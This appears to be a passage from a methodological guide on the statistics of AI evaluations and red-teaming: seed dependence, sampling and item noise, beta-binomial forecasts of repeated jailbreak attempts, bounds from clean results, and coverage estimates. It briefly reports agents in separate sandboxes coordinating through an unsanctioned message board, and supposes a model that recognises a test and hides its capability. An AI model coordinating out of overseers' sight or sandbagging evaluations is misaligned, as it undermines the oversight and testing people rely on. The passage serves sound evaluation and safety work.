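Even a weak effect matters if it shifts many items in the same direction. A correlation of only about 0.025 among 173 questions would give their average a design effect of 1 + 172 × 0.025, or 5.3. In simulations, Ali's method always detected a shared factor of that strength with 173 questions, but only 47% of the time with 43.

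Anything else that all questions in a run share can have the same effect. Ali also drew five example questions for each run and put them at the start of every prompt. One model copied the examples' answer letters. The shuffle test works here too, with the set of examples as the label instead of the seed.

### Sampling noise and item noise

Separate runs let an evaluator measure how much of a score's uncertainty comes from the model's random draws and how much from the choice of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a single result this way:

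total variance = item variance + sampling variance

Item variance is the variance of the model's chance of success across items. Sampling variance is the variance of scores between answers to the same item, averaged over all items. In Miller's example of 500 items with chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.083 is item variance and 0.167 is sampling variance. Averaging K separate runs per item reduces the sampling variance to 0.167/K but leaves the item variance unchanged.

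Averaging the K answers to each item and taking the variance of these averages overestimates the item variance, because each average still contains some sampling noise. With five runs, the result would be 0.083 + 0.167/5 = 0.117, which is 40% too high. Wang subtracts an estimate of the excess, which is the mean variance within items (calculated with a divisor of K) divided by K − 1. The correction matters most when comparing two similar models, because the true item variance of the difference between their scores is small. In a test on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimates were off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

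Sampling noise is often larger than item noise in such a comparison. On MATH500, the standard error from sampling was typically about twice that from the choice of items. On the programming benchmark CRUXEval, sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same at both temperatures. A lower temperature therefore doesn't necessarily make a single-run comparison more precise.

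Extra runs help a lot when sampling noise dominates. Wang compared two versions of a model in training on SWE-bench Verified, where the standard error from items was about a sixth of that from sampling. Averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total standard error to about 24% of what it is with one answer.

These calculations assume that every answer uses new random numbers. If the ten runs in Miller's example are exact copies, the answers to each item never vary, so the analyst will estimate a sampling variance of zero and attribute the whole variance of 0.25 to the items. The error bar for the wider population of questions will still be right, at ±4.4 points, because the item averages vary as much as single answers do. The error bar for the fixed list will be zero, although it should be ±3.6 points. An evaluator who reports only the fixed-list error bar could mistake a single lucky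 run for a perfectly stable score.

### Giving two models the same random numbers

Sharing random numbers can also be useful. Researchers comparing two designs in a computer simulation have long given both the same random numbers, so that chance favors neither. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) places the language model version, coupled generation, in this tradition. Benz and colleagues give two models the same prompt and the same random numbers at every step, and compare their scores.

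In the earlier example, a model with probabilities of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C chose C when the random numbers were 0.2 and 0.9. With the same random numbers, a second model with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has totals of −0.16 for B and −0.30 for C, so it chooses B. When two models share random numbers under this method, their answers can differ only where their probabilities differ. Two identical models would always give the same answer, so the evaluator would see at once that neither is better.

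The gain depends on the covariance between the two scores over repeated draws:

Var(difference, separate draws) = Var(difference, shared draws) + 2 × Cov(scores under shared draws)

Sharing random seeds makes a comparison of two models more precise if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same random numbers. Suppose one model answers a two-option question correctly 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. With separate draws, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. With shared draws, the better model is right whenever the other is, so the scores differ in only 10% of runs and the variance is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. The evaluator then needs 64% fewer runs for the same precision.

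Benz and colleagues prove that sharing seeds reduces the variance for two-option questions and for sufficiently similar models that answer with a single token. In an experiment with two small Llama models on computer science questions, sharing seeds reached the same error with 40% fewer samples. The reduction was up to 75% for very similar models, such as a model and its compressed version, and close to zero for very different ones. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) similarly finds that reusing seeds in an economic simulation helps only when the outcomes are positively correlated. As presented, coupled generation also requires models with the same token vocabulary. It reduces only sampling noise, so it can't replace a larger set of items.

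The two models' runs are no longer independent, because one model's result now helps predict the other's. This is harmless if the analyst subtracts the scores run by run, but treating the two sets of runs as separate would make the error bar on the difference too wide. If the analyst averages the two models' scores instead, treating the runs as separate would make the error bar too narrow. In the example with 90% and 80%, shared draws reduce the variance of the difference by 64% but raise the variance of the average by the same 64%. Someone who wants to know how hard a question is for models in general should therefore use separate draws.

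Sharing random draws can also change win rates and the rankings based on them. In the same example, the better model wins 18% of comparisons and loses 8% with separate draws, but wins 10% and loses none with shared draws. Its lead is 10 points in both cases, but with more than two models, a ranking that counts only wins and ignores ties can change. When Benz and colleagues ranked six Llama models by win rate, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it tied for first with separate draws, but the original ranked first alone with shared draws. Evaluators who use win rates should therefore say how they drew the random numbers.

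Coupling requires the models to use the same random numbers, but those numbers should differ between items. An evaluator can meet both conditions by deriving each seed from the item and the run number and using that seed for every model.

### State that passes between runs

New seeds don't make runs separate if one run can affect another. In the simplest case, a response cache stores the answer to each prompt and returns it when the same prompt arrives again, so a hundred requests at a high temperature can produce one random draw and 99 copies. A cache that stores only the model's calculations for the prompt doesn't have this effect, because the software still draws new tokens each time.

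Memory and files can carry information from one attempt to the next without making the responses identical. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations may begin its second attempt with what it learned in the first. An agent that works in a folder may leave a corrected program, an installed tool or even the solution where the next agent may find it. The responses still all look different, so the distinct-response ratio is close to 1.

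Agents that run at the same time can also exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by the evaluation organisation METR, describes OpenAI agents that coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used it, so an evaluator could not count their results as 1,200 independent trials.

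The order of the results can reveal this kind of dependence. Suppose 100 runs of a task include 40 failures and 60 successes. If the runs are separate, the results should switch between failure and success about 48 times (2 × 40 × 60/100). If all 40 failures come first, there is only one switch, and an early run has probably left something behind that helped the later ones. The evaluator can shuffle the results repeatedly to see how unusual the original number of switches is. A change in the model or server during the test could produce the same pattern, so the evaluator should also repeat some of the later runs in a fresh environment.

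This test works poorly when the runs happen at the same time or when the useful file was there from the start. In those cases, the evaluator has to inspect what each run could read and write. When later runs had help that the first did not, their success rate does not measure how often the model succeeds unaided. Widening the error bar does not correct this, so the evaluator has to discard those runs and repeat them from a clean state.

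## How many independent trials a set of attack attempts contains

New seeds and a clean state keep one run from affecting another, but they don't make all requests equally hard. A model may comply with one harmful request a third of the time and with another almost never. Two attempts on the same request therefore tend to have the same result, even though neither influenced the other. This dependence changes how often a long series of attempts will include a success, and how much evidence a series with no successes provides.

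### One success rate for every request

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K. So

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, so at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that every request has the same p. They warn that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests that vary in difficulty.

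In one repeated-sampling experiment, testers sampled 100 responses to each of 50 requests, and the model complied at least once with half of the requests. The effect of sampling more responses depends on whether every request has the same compliance rate. If so, that rate is about 0.7%, and with 1,000 responses per request the model would comply at least once with 99.9% of them. If instead half of the requests have a rate of 10% and the model never complies with the rest, the share would stay at 50% however many more responses the testers sampled.

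The two cases give the same share of requests with a success but different numbers of successes per request. Most requests would have no success or one if they all had a single rate, whereas with two kinds of request, half would have about ten successes and half would have none.

### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model gives each request its own success rate and treats attempts on that request as independent once its rate is fixed. The rates come from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use it for repeated attempts at mathematics problems and give these formulas:

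mean success rate = α / (α + β)

ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation between two attempts on the same request. If α and β are large, the requests have similar success rates and ρ is close to 0. If α and β are close to 0, nearly every request always succeeds or always fails, and ρ is close to 1.

A high ρ can arise because some problems are harder than others, even if no attempt influences the next. Bay and Yearick analysed five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. Attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.40. Almost all of it came from differences in difficulty between problems, and changes in a problem's success rate between sessions contributed only about 0.0007. Someone who knew a problem's success rate could treat the attempts at it as independent, but an evaluator usually doesn't know it.

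The chance that K attempts on one request all fail is a product of K fractions:

P(no success) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + K − 1)/(α + β + K − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. Suppose the mean success rate is 1% and ρ is 0.1. Then α + β = 9, so α is 0.09 and β is 8.91. The first attempt has a 1% chance of success. After 89 failures, the 90th attempt has a chance of 0.09/98, or about 0.09%, because that many failures suggest the request is a hard one. The 90 fractions multiply to 0.80, so 90 attempts on one request succeed at least once about 20% of the time, compared with 60% under the usual formula.

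Bay and Yearick prove that the usual formula always errs in this direction when success rates vary around a given mean. Easy requests would have succeeded anyway, so their extra successes don't make up for the failures on hard requests.

The size of the error is less certain, because the mean and ρ don't determine the whole distribution of success rates. The 20% figure depends on the beta curve being roughly right. If 9% of requests instead had a success rate of 11% and the others never succeeded, the mean would still be 1% and ρ would still be 0.1, but 90 attempts on a random request would succeed at least once only 9% of the time.

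### Estimating ρ from success counts

To estimate ρ, an evaluator needs the number of successes and attempts for each request. In this invented log, a team has made ten attempts on each of ten requests:

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 10 attempts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The mean success rate is 10%. A standard estimator compares the variance between requests with the variance within them:

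ρ = (B − W) / [B + (m − 1)W]

Here m is the number of attempts per request, B is m times the variance of the requests' success rates, and W is the average variance of the results within a request. If all requests had the same underlying success rate, B and W would be about equal and the estimate of ρ would be close to 0. In this log, B is 0.289 and W is 0.071, so the estimate is 0.23.

Ten requests are too few to estimate ρ precisely. Dropping request 10 lowers the estimate to 0.10. More attempts on the same requests help only a little. Bay and Yearick estimated ρ from earlier logs with 10,000 attempts per mathematics problem, and one of their four confidence intervals still ran from 0.24 to 0.54.

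An overdispersion test checks whether the counts vary more than a single success rate would allow. Robert Tarone published a widely used one in 1979. It adds up the squared distances between each count cᵢ and its expected value, mᵢp, where mᵢ is the number of attempts on request i and p is the overall success rate:

S = Σ (cᵢ − mᵢp)² / [p(1 − p)]

Z = (S − total attempts) / √[2 × Σ mᵢ(mᵢ − 1)]

If there is a single success rate, S should be close to the number of attempts and Z close to 0. In the log, the squared distances add up to 26, so S is 26/0.09 = 289, far above the 100 attempts. The denominator of Z is √1,800, or 42.4, and Z is 4.5.

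The normal distribution gives a Z this large a probability of about 4 in a million, but that approximation is poor with only ten successes. If we scatter ten successes at random over the 100 attempts, the counts are at least this uneven about 9 times in 10,000. This p-value is about 200 times larger, but it is still strong evidence against a single rate. Random scattering is therefore the better method for small logs. The test also can't identify the cause of the overdispersion, which could be requests of different difficulty or a seed shared by several runs on one request.

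A mean of 0.10 and a ρ of 0.23 imply that α is about 0.33 and β about 2.94. With these values, the beta-binomial predicts that 6.0 of the ten requests will have no success in ten attempts, and the log has six such requests. A single success rate of 10% for every request predicts 3.5.

The choice of model matters more for a forecast. With 100 attempts per request, a single success rate for all requests implies that practically every request will succeed at least once, while the beta-binomial predicts that 70% will. An analyst who treats each request's observed rate as exact would predict 40%, because the six requests without a success would be assigned a rate of zero.

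### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested such forecasts against real attempts. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and combined three automated attacks, two target models and two judges into 12 settings. In each setting they made 10,000 attempts per request, which showed how many requests succeed within 1,000 attempts. They then fitted a beta-binomial to the success counts from 100 of the attempts on each request and predicted the result for 1,000.

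Their main estimator starts from the share of requests that are still unbroken after n attempts:

share unbroken after N = share unbroken after n × (n/N)^α

If α is 0.37, ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share by a factor of only 2.3. If every attempt had the same success rate, each additional one would reduce the share by the same percentage.

The predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 points for the comparison method, which takes each observed rate as exact. That method is a weak competitor because it predicts no successes on any request that had none in the first 100 attempts, so the average error of 1.7 points is more informative than the improvement. The largest error was 6 points, a forecast of 82.5% where the true share was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency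 to underestimate, which makes a model look safer than it is.

The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. For two of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, A and B, the fitted parameters imply that A succeeds on 27% of single attempts and B on 15%. But ρ is about 0.63 for A and 0.28 for B, so repeated attempts help B much more. B overtakes A at about 15 attempts per request, and after 1,000 attempts B has broken 93% of requests and A has broken 75%. Across the 12 settings, the fitted parameters imply values of ρ from 0.06 to 0.63, so the 0.1 in the example above is toward the low end.

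Goodness-of-fit tests supported the beta-binomial in nine settings, were borderline in one and rejected it in two. Where the fit was poor, unusually many requests succeeded almost always or almost never. The beta curve also implies that every request will succeed eventually. Feng and colleagues propose an extension in which a share π of the requests can never succeed, so the forecast levels off at 1 − π. π is hard to estimate from 100 attempts because a request with a rate of zero looks the same as one with a rate of 1 in 10,000. Their tests stop at 1,000 attempts, and longer forecasts would be riskier.

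The forecasts are for more attempts on requests from the same benchmark, and a different set of requests could have different values of α and β. Within the benchmark, the method needs few requests. Fitting the model to only 40 of the 159 raised the average error to 2.9 points.

They also distinguish attempts on fresh requests from repeated attempts on one request. If each attempt targets a newly drawn request, no two attempts share a request's difficulty, and the usual formula is correct with p equal to the mean rate. In the earlier example, 90 attempts on 90 fresh requests have a 60% chance of at least one success, compared with 20% for 90 attempts on one request. A provider should therefore use the usual formula to estimate the chance that any of many unrelated attackers will succeed, and the beta-binomial to estimate the chance that a single persistent attacker with one goal will.

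### When no attempt succeeds

Fresh requests are still related if they share some other origin, such as a template. Suppose a team writes 25 attempts from each of 20 templates, 500 in total. The mean success rate is again 1%, and ρ is 0.1 between attempts from the same template. How likely are all 500 to fail?

| Calculation | Chance of no success |
|---|---|
| 500 independent attempts: 0.99^500 | 0.7% |
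| Beta-binomial: 0.884^20, where 0.884 is the chance for one template | 8% |
| Effective sample size in the usual formula: 0.99^147 | 23% |

A clean result is about 13 times as likely under the beta-binomial model as under independence. So a team that ignored the templates would greatly overestimate how strongly a clean result supports a rate below 1%.

The last row uses the effective sample size, which is 500 divided by the design effect of 3.4. This is only a rough shortcut when successes are rare. One problem is that it changes the expected number of successes. With a 1% success rate, 500 attempts produce five successes on average whether or not they are clustered, since clustering only bunches the successes together. With 147 attempts, the expected number is about 1.5, so zero successes is much less surprising.

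The shortcut's answer is impossible in this case, because with a mean of 1% and a ρ of 0.1, the chance of a clean result must be between 1% and 16%, whatever the distribution of template rates. It is highest when 9% of templates have a rate of 11% and the others never succeed. Under the beta-binomial, the 500 attempts have the same chance of a clean result as about 246 independent ones. The number of independent trials in a log therefore depends on the question. This log contains 147 for estimating the mean rate and about 246 for interpreting a clean result.

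If no attempt succeeds, an evaluator can report an upper bound on the mean success rate. The usual 95% bound is the highest rate that would give at least a 5% chance of seeing no successes. For the 500 attempts, it is 0.6% if ρ is 0, 1.2% if ρ is 0.1 and 2.4% if ρ is 0.3. If ρ is 1, the 500 attempts are equivalent to 20 independent attempts, one per template, and the bound is 14%.

A clean log contains no information about which of these values of ρ is right. When every count is zero, the estimator of ρ and Tarone's S both become zero divided by zero. The evaluator has to get ρ from other data, such as results from the same templates used against a weaker model. Since ρ may differ between models, it is safer to report the bound for several plausible values.

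### What a clean result can certify

An upper bound doesn't say how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses: the model produces harmful output at some rate p, or at half that rate. After n independent prompts without a harmful output, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and a p of 1%, this is 0.073, so the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. For a p of 0.1% it is 0.77, and the clean result hardly matters. The rarer the harm, the more prompts a test needs:

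| Higher rate | Prompts needed to halve its odds | Prompts needed to cut its odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks can certify a low rate of common harms but not of rare, catastrophic ones. If 100,000 prompts is the practical limit, a clean result can't halve the odds once p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and developers need other kinds of evidence. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur describes its mathematics as elementary and traces it to a 1983 article on medical trials. The harm rates are assumptions, so the table shows what a test could establish at a given rate, not which rates real models have.

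Kaur claims in the abstract that, for 520 prompts and a p of 1%, a clean result outweighs a single reproduced failure. In the calculation behind this claim, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output, but both results favour the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges later in the paper. The higher rate implies about five harmful outputs in 520 and the lower rate about three, so a single one fits the lower rate better. The claim is easy to misread as a reason to discount a failure, but a failure still proves that the model can produce the harmful output.

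All of these numbers depend on the prompts being independent. Kaur mentions clusters of ten prompts with a ρ of 0.1 as a modest case of dependence, but doesn't recalculate the results with those values. With 52 such clusters, the factor of 14 falls to about 6 under a beta-binomial model, assuming that ρ is the same under both hypotheses. That is less than the tenfold cut in the odds that the paper attributes to AdvBench's 520 prompts.

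Under another of the paper's standards, a model with a 1% rate of harmful outputs should have less than a 5% chance of passing without producing one. Clustering raises that chance from 0.5% to 2.6%, which still meets the standard. The effective-sample-size shortcut gives 6.4%, which would wrongly suggest that the standard isn't met. However, AdvBench may be more clustered than this calculation assumes, given how many near-duplicates *Intent Laundering* found in it.

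Even if the attempts were independent, a clean result would limit the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no limit on the rate of harm in use if the test rarely includes the kind of request that is dangerous.

### The campaign as one trial

Kaur counts an expert's whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many probes it contains. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or seed, and with no shared state.

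When no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate depends heavily on what counts as one trial. Suppose an expert sends 100 probes and none succeeds. Treating them as 100 independent trials gives an upper bound of 3%, at 95% confidence, on the success rate per probe. Treating the whole campaign as one trial gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that another such campaign would succeed. Five failed campaigns would reduce that bound to 45%.

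A single failed campaign by expert red teamers can be strong evidence that a model is not dangerous if we know how often such campaigns succeed. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failure cuts the odds by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to have the same effect if a dangerous model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. Adding probes to a campaign can raise q₁, which makes a failure more informative.

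A high q₁ alone does not make a red team's failure strong evidence. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, the campaign succeeds against almost any model, and even five failures in a row cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6. Kaur therefore considers an attack success rate the wrong measure of how much a red team's failure proves.

These calculations depend on numbers that red teams seldom have. To measure q₁, they must run the campaign several times against a model known to have the dangerous capability, and according to Kaur almost no laboratory reports the result. A few runs also give only a rough estimate. If nine of ten campaigns succeed against the reference model, the 95% confidence interval for q₁ runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, with q₀ still at 10%, a failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of two instead of nine. Measuring q₀ is harder still, because the team needs a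 model it already knows to be acceptable.

A model that recognises the test and hides its capability would lower the true q₁ further. Separate campaigns can also be dependent. Two operators with the same training may try the same ideas in the same order, so a new operator doesn't guarantee an independent trial. If five such campaigns fail, the correct factor may be closer to the factor for one failure than the factor for five. Kaur doesn't estimate the correlation between campaigns, and a red team would need many repeated campaigns to measure it.

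### Four of 328 prompts

A published result for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, leaves the unit unclear. According to Kaur, the model card describes a test of 328 held-out prompts, four of which drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Users receive individual responses, so the share of harmful responses matters more for a deployment decision. Kaur says this share can't be calculated from the card, which gives the number of prompts with a harmful response but not the number of harmful responses.

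The exact share of harmful responses is missing, but we can narrow it down if a prompt counted as harmful whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful. The four harmful prompts then produced between four and 20 harmful responses, which is 0.24% to 1.2% of the 1,640. If the testers used another rule, such as the average over the five responses, some of the other 324 prompts could also have produced harmful responses, and the share could exceed 1.2%.

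Calculating an error bar as if the 1,640 responses were independent would be a mistake. If all five responses to each of the four prompts were harmful, the naive interval would run from about 0.7% to 1.9%, less than half as wide as the interval for prompts. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses were affected in one of the four cases, which suggests some correlation within prompts. If responses were independent and about 1% of them were harmful, two or more harmful responses to the same prompt would be rare.

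Even the interval for prompts assumes that the 328 prompts are unrelated. If the four cases came from one template, they might represent a single weakness, and the interval would be too narrow. Each prompt's template and number of harmful responses would be enough to estimate the dependence among responses to the same prompt and among prompts from the same template.

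## Why similar attacks make coverage look complete

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that red teams mainly aim for coverage, which it describes as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". But a corrected error bar doesn't show how many different failures a red team has found or missed.

### Attempts, failures and coverage

Suppose a system has 50 possible failures (a real team would not know this number), and a red team's first 1,000 attempts expose ten of them. The team has time for another 1,000 attempts, and can either reword the attacks that worked or try new ideas.

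| Log | Attempts | Successes | Distinct failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 attempts | 1,000 | 60 | 10 | 20% |
| After 1,000 rewordings | 2,000 | 660 | 10 | 20% |
| After 1,000 attempts at new ideas | 2,000 | 80 | 18 | 36% |

Rewording attacks raises the share of attempts that succeed from 6% to 33% and exposes nothing new. Trying new ideas lowers that share to 4% but nearly doubles the coverage. A reader who saw only the success rates would probably think the rewording team had been more thorough.

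To count distinct failures, the team needs a rule for when two successful attacks expose the same one. Grouping prompts by their text helps, but differently worded prompts can exploit the same weakness. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest several rules in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Under one, a failure counts as new if existing fixes would not address it, which is useful to a developer because each new failure then needs further work to fix.

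A fixed list of categories is simpler, but a short list makes coverage look complete quickly. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) sensibly reports unique validated vulnerabilities instead of the number of prompts produced. However, its coverage score is the number of threat categories reached, out of six, so six successes, one in each category, could be enough for a perfect score.

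### Counting variants by their components

The research organisation FAR.AI has proposed a formula for discounting similar attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built attacks from 67 components, which can be combined into more than 100 million variants. They drew 1,000 variants largely at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. A variant counted as "universal" if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains.

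Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random variants and 385 of the chosen ones were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. No variant was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 385 variants may represent far fewer than 385 weaknesses. To estimate how many are distinct, the formula compares the components of each pair of variants. It ignores components that every variant in the pool contains, then calculates the Jaccard similarity of the rest, with components in place of shingles. The formula also gives each variant a weight w, its estimated chance of passing a quick screen and then a test of about 100 attempts, so variants that fail count for little or nothing. The effective number of variants is

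N_eff = (Σw)² / (wᵀRw)

R is the table of pairwise overlaps, with 1 for each variant's overlap with itself. The denominator is the sum of all the overlaps in R, each multiplied by the weights of its two variants.

Suppose ten variants each have a weight of 1 and three components. All ten share two components, which the other variants in the pool lack, and each has a third component of its own. Any two of the ten share two of their four distinct components, an overlap of 0.5. The numerator is 10² = 100. In the denominator, the ten variants contribute 1 each and the 90 ordered pairs contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 55. The ten variants therefore count as 100/55, or about 1.8 variants.

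Dividing 10 by a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, with the overlap of 0.5 used as ρ, gives the same result. Adding 90 more variants built on the same two components would raise the effective number only to 1.98, and it can never exceed 2.

Timm and colleagues also calculate the effective number without the overlaps, which is 10 in this example. They call the ratio of the two numbers, here 5.5, the redundancy factor. They use it to estimate that finding one universal variant would cost an attacker $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology, where they found none. They publish these costs but not the redundancy factors, so readers can't tell from the leaderboard how many of the 385 variants are effectively distinct.

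Multiplying by the redundancy factor is hard to justify for this attacker, who tests the variants in random order. If ten of 1,000 variants work, the attacker will need about 91 tries on average to find the first, whether the ten are near-copies or completely different. Redundancy matters more to the defender, who may be able to stop ten similar variants with one fix.

Component overlap is also only an indirect measure of whether two variants succeed for the same reason. Timm and colleagues found that some components had little effect on success or even reduced it, but sharing one of these raises the overlap as much as sharing one that contributes to success. Two variants with no components in common may also exploit the same weakness. The correlation between two variants' results on the same requests would be more direct evidence of whether they succeed for the same reason.

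### Mean, best and union success

Comparing which requests each attack variant succeeds on can show whether additional variants expose anything new. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) recommend reporting three figures for a declared set of variants. The mean is the average success rate across the variants, the best is the highest rate of any single variant, and the union is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. Variants are complementary if they succeed on different requests, which makes the union larger than the best.

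They tested two families of automated attacks on small open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench and one automated judge. The first family has three templates, which they ran for one, two or three rounds. The second has two settings with six values each, which gives 36 configurations. The rates below for the templates are from the three-round runs.

| Attack family | Target model | Mean | Best | Union |
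|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three templates | Mistral-7B | 59% | 69% | 88% |
| Three templates | Qwen3-0.6B | 67% | 75% | 93% |
| 36 configurations | Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| 36 configurations | Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| 36 configurations | Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 17% | 43% |

The share of requests broken by at least one template is 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share broken by the best single template. On Mistral-7B, the best template failed on 31 requests, but one or both of the other templates broke 19 of them. A defender who tested only the best template would have missed these 19.

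The larger union doesn't prove that the templates have different strengths, because using three templates also gives three tries at each request. If the templates' successes on Mistral-7B were independent across requests, all three would fail on 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 = 6.6% of requests, and the union would be 93%. The actual union of 88% is slightly lower, and the same is true for both models after one, two and three rounds. If each template were much better on its own kind of request, the union would be higher than independence predicts. Maple and colleagues didn't run the best template three times for comparison, so repetition alone might account for much of the gain.

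The 36 configurations show the same problem more clearly. On Qwen3-0.6B, six of them together succeeded on 83 requests, and the other 30 added only two. Those six left out the text alteration that, by the study's definition, characterises the attack, and they differed from one another in only one setting. The best of the six succeeded on only 52 requests, and much of the increase from 52 to 83 may come from trying again.

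The mean also depends heavily on which variants the evaluator declares. Of the 36 configurations, 24 never succeeded against Qwen3-0.6B. Without them, the mean would triple from 7% to 21%, while the best and the union would stay the same. Adding variants can raise the union but never lower it. Evaluators should fix the set of variants before testing and compare unions only between sets of similar size.

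Even a union of 100% covers only the 100 requests in the test, so it doesn't amount to complete coverage.

### The Good–Turing estimate

How can a team estimate the failures it hasn't seen? One method comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. It uses the failures that a team has seen exactly once:

chance that the next observation is new ≈ failures seen once / observations

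Suppose a log contains 200 successful attacks, and 20 of the failures in it occur only once. If any one of the 200 attacks had come last, it would have revealed a new failure only if that failure appears nowhere else in the log. This is true of 20 of them, so the chance that the next success will reveal a new failure is about 10%. Dividing 20 by the total number of attempts, successful or not, gives the chance that the next attempt will reveal one.

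The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the observations does not change their joint probability. This lets us treat any success as if it had come last. Suppose the team replays each of the 200 successes until the log contains five copies of it. The log then has 1,000 successes and no failure that occurs only once, so the estimate falls from 10% to zero, although the team has learned nothing about other failures.

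A careful team can also make this mistake by rerunning each of the 20 rare successes once to check that it is reproducible. The log will then contain 220 successes and no failure that appears only once, so the estimate is again zero. Reproducibility checks are good practice, but their results belong in a separate log.

The opposite error occurs when a team counts rewordings as separate failures. If the team classifies 200 successes by wording and no two are worded the same, every failure appears once and the estimate is 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) acknowledges a milder version of this problem. Its automatic grouping leaves some paraphrases separate, which inflates the number of units seen once, so the paper treats its estimates as upper bounds. It also notes that its samples arrive in groups and are therefore not exchangeable in their original order.

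One way to deal with related attempts is to treat each campaign as a single observation that can expose several failures. If 20 failures have each appeared in only one of ten independent campaigns, the next campaign should find about two new ones (20/10). Replays within a campaign don't affect this estimate. But if the operators all use the same prompts, fewer failures will be unique to one campaign, and the estimate will be too low.

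### From software testing to AI systems

The Good–Turing estimate has already proved useful in software testing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzers, which look for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The inputs correspond to animals that an ecologist catches, and the behaviours they trigger, such as different paths through the code, correspond to species.

Treating all behaviours as species also helps when no test has failed. An undiscovered bug would show up as a new behaviour, so the chance of a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug. Böhme ran an adaptive fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The fuzzer used earlier results to choose new inputs, which breaks the assumption of independent draws, but the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew.

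This result may not carry over to red teams, which have far smaller logs than fuzzers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for the estimate that holds for any distribution of independent observations. With 200 observations and 95% confidence, the estimate could be off by up to 36 percentage points, so an estimate of 10% guarantees only that the true chance is below 46%. The error will usually be smaller than this worst-case bound, but reducing the bound to 5 points would take more than 10,000 observations.

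*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers to one question. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. This is close to the assumed true value of 21%, but one more or one fewer meaning that occurred once would have moved the estimate to 27% or 13%. The paper proposes a correction that pulls unstable estimates towards 50%. It wouldn't help with the replayed log, because it leaves an estimate of exactly zero at zero.

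Li and colleagues adapt the method to testing before an AI system's release. A developer who keeps checking the estimate can stop when it happens to be low. To account for this, they calculate an upper bound after every test, and all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability. The developer can therefore check as often as they like and stop when the bound is low enough.

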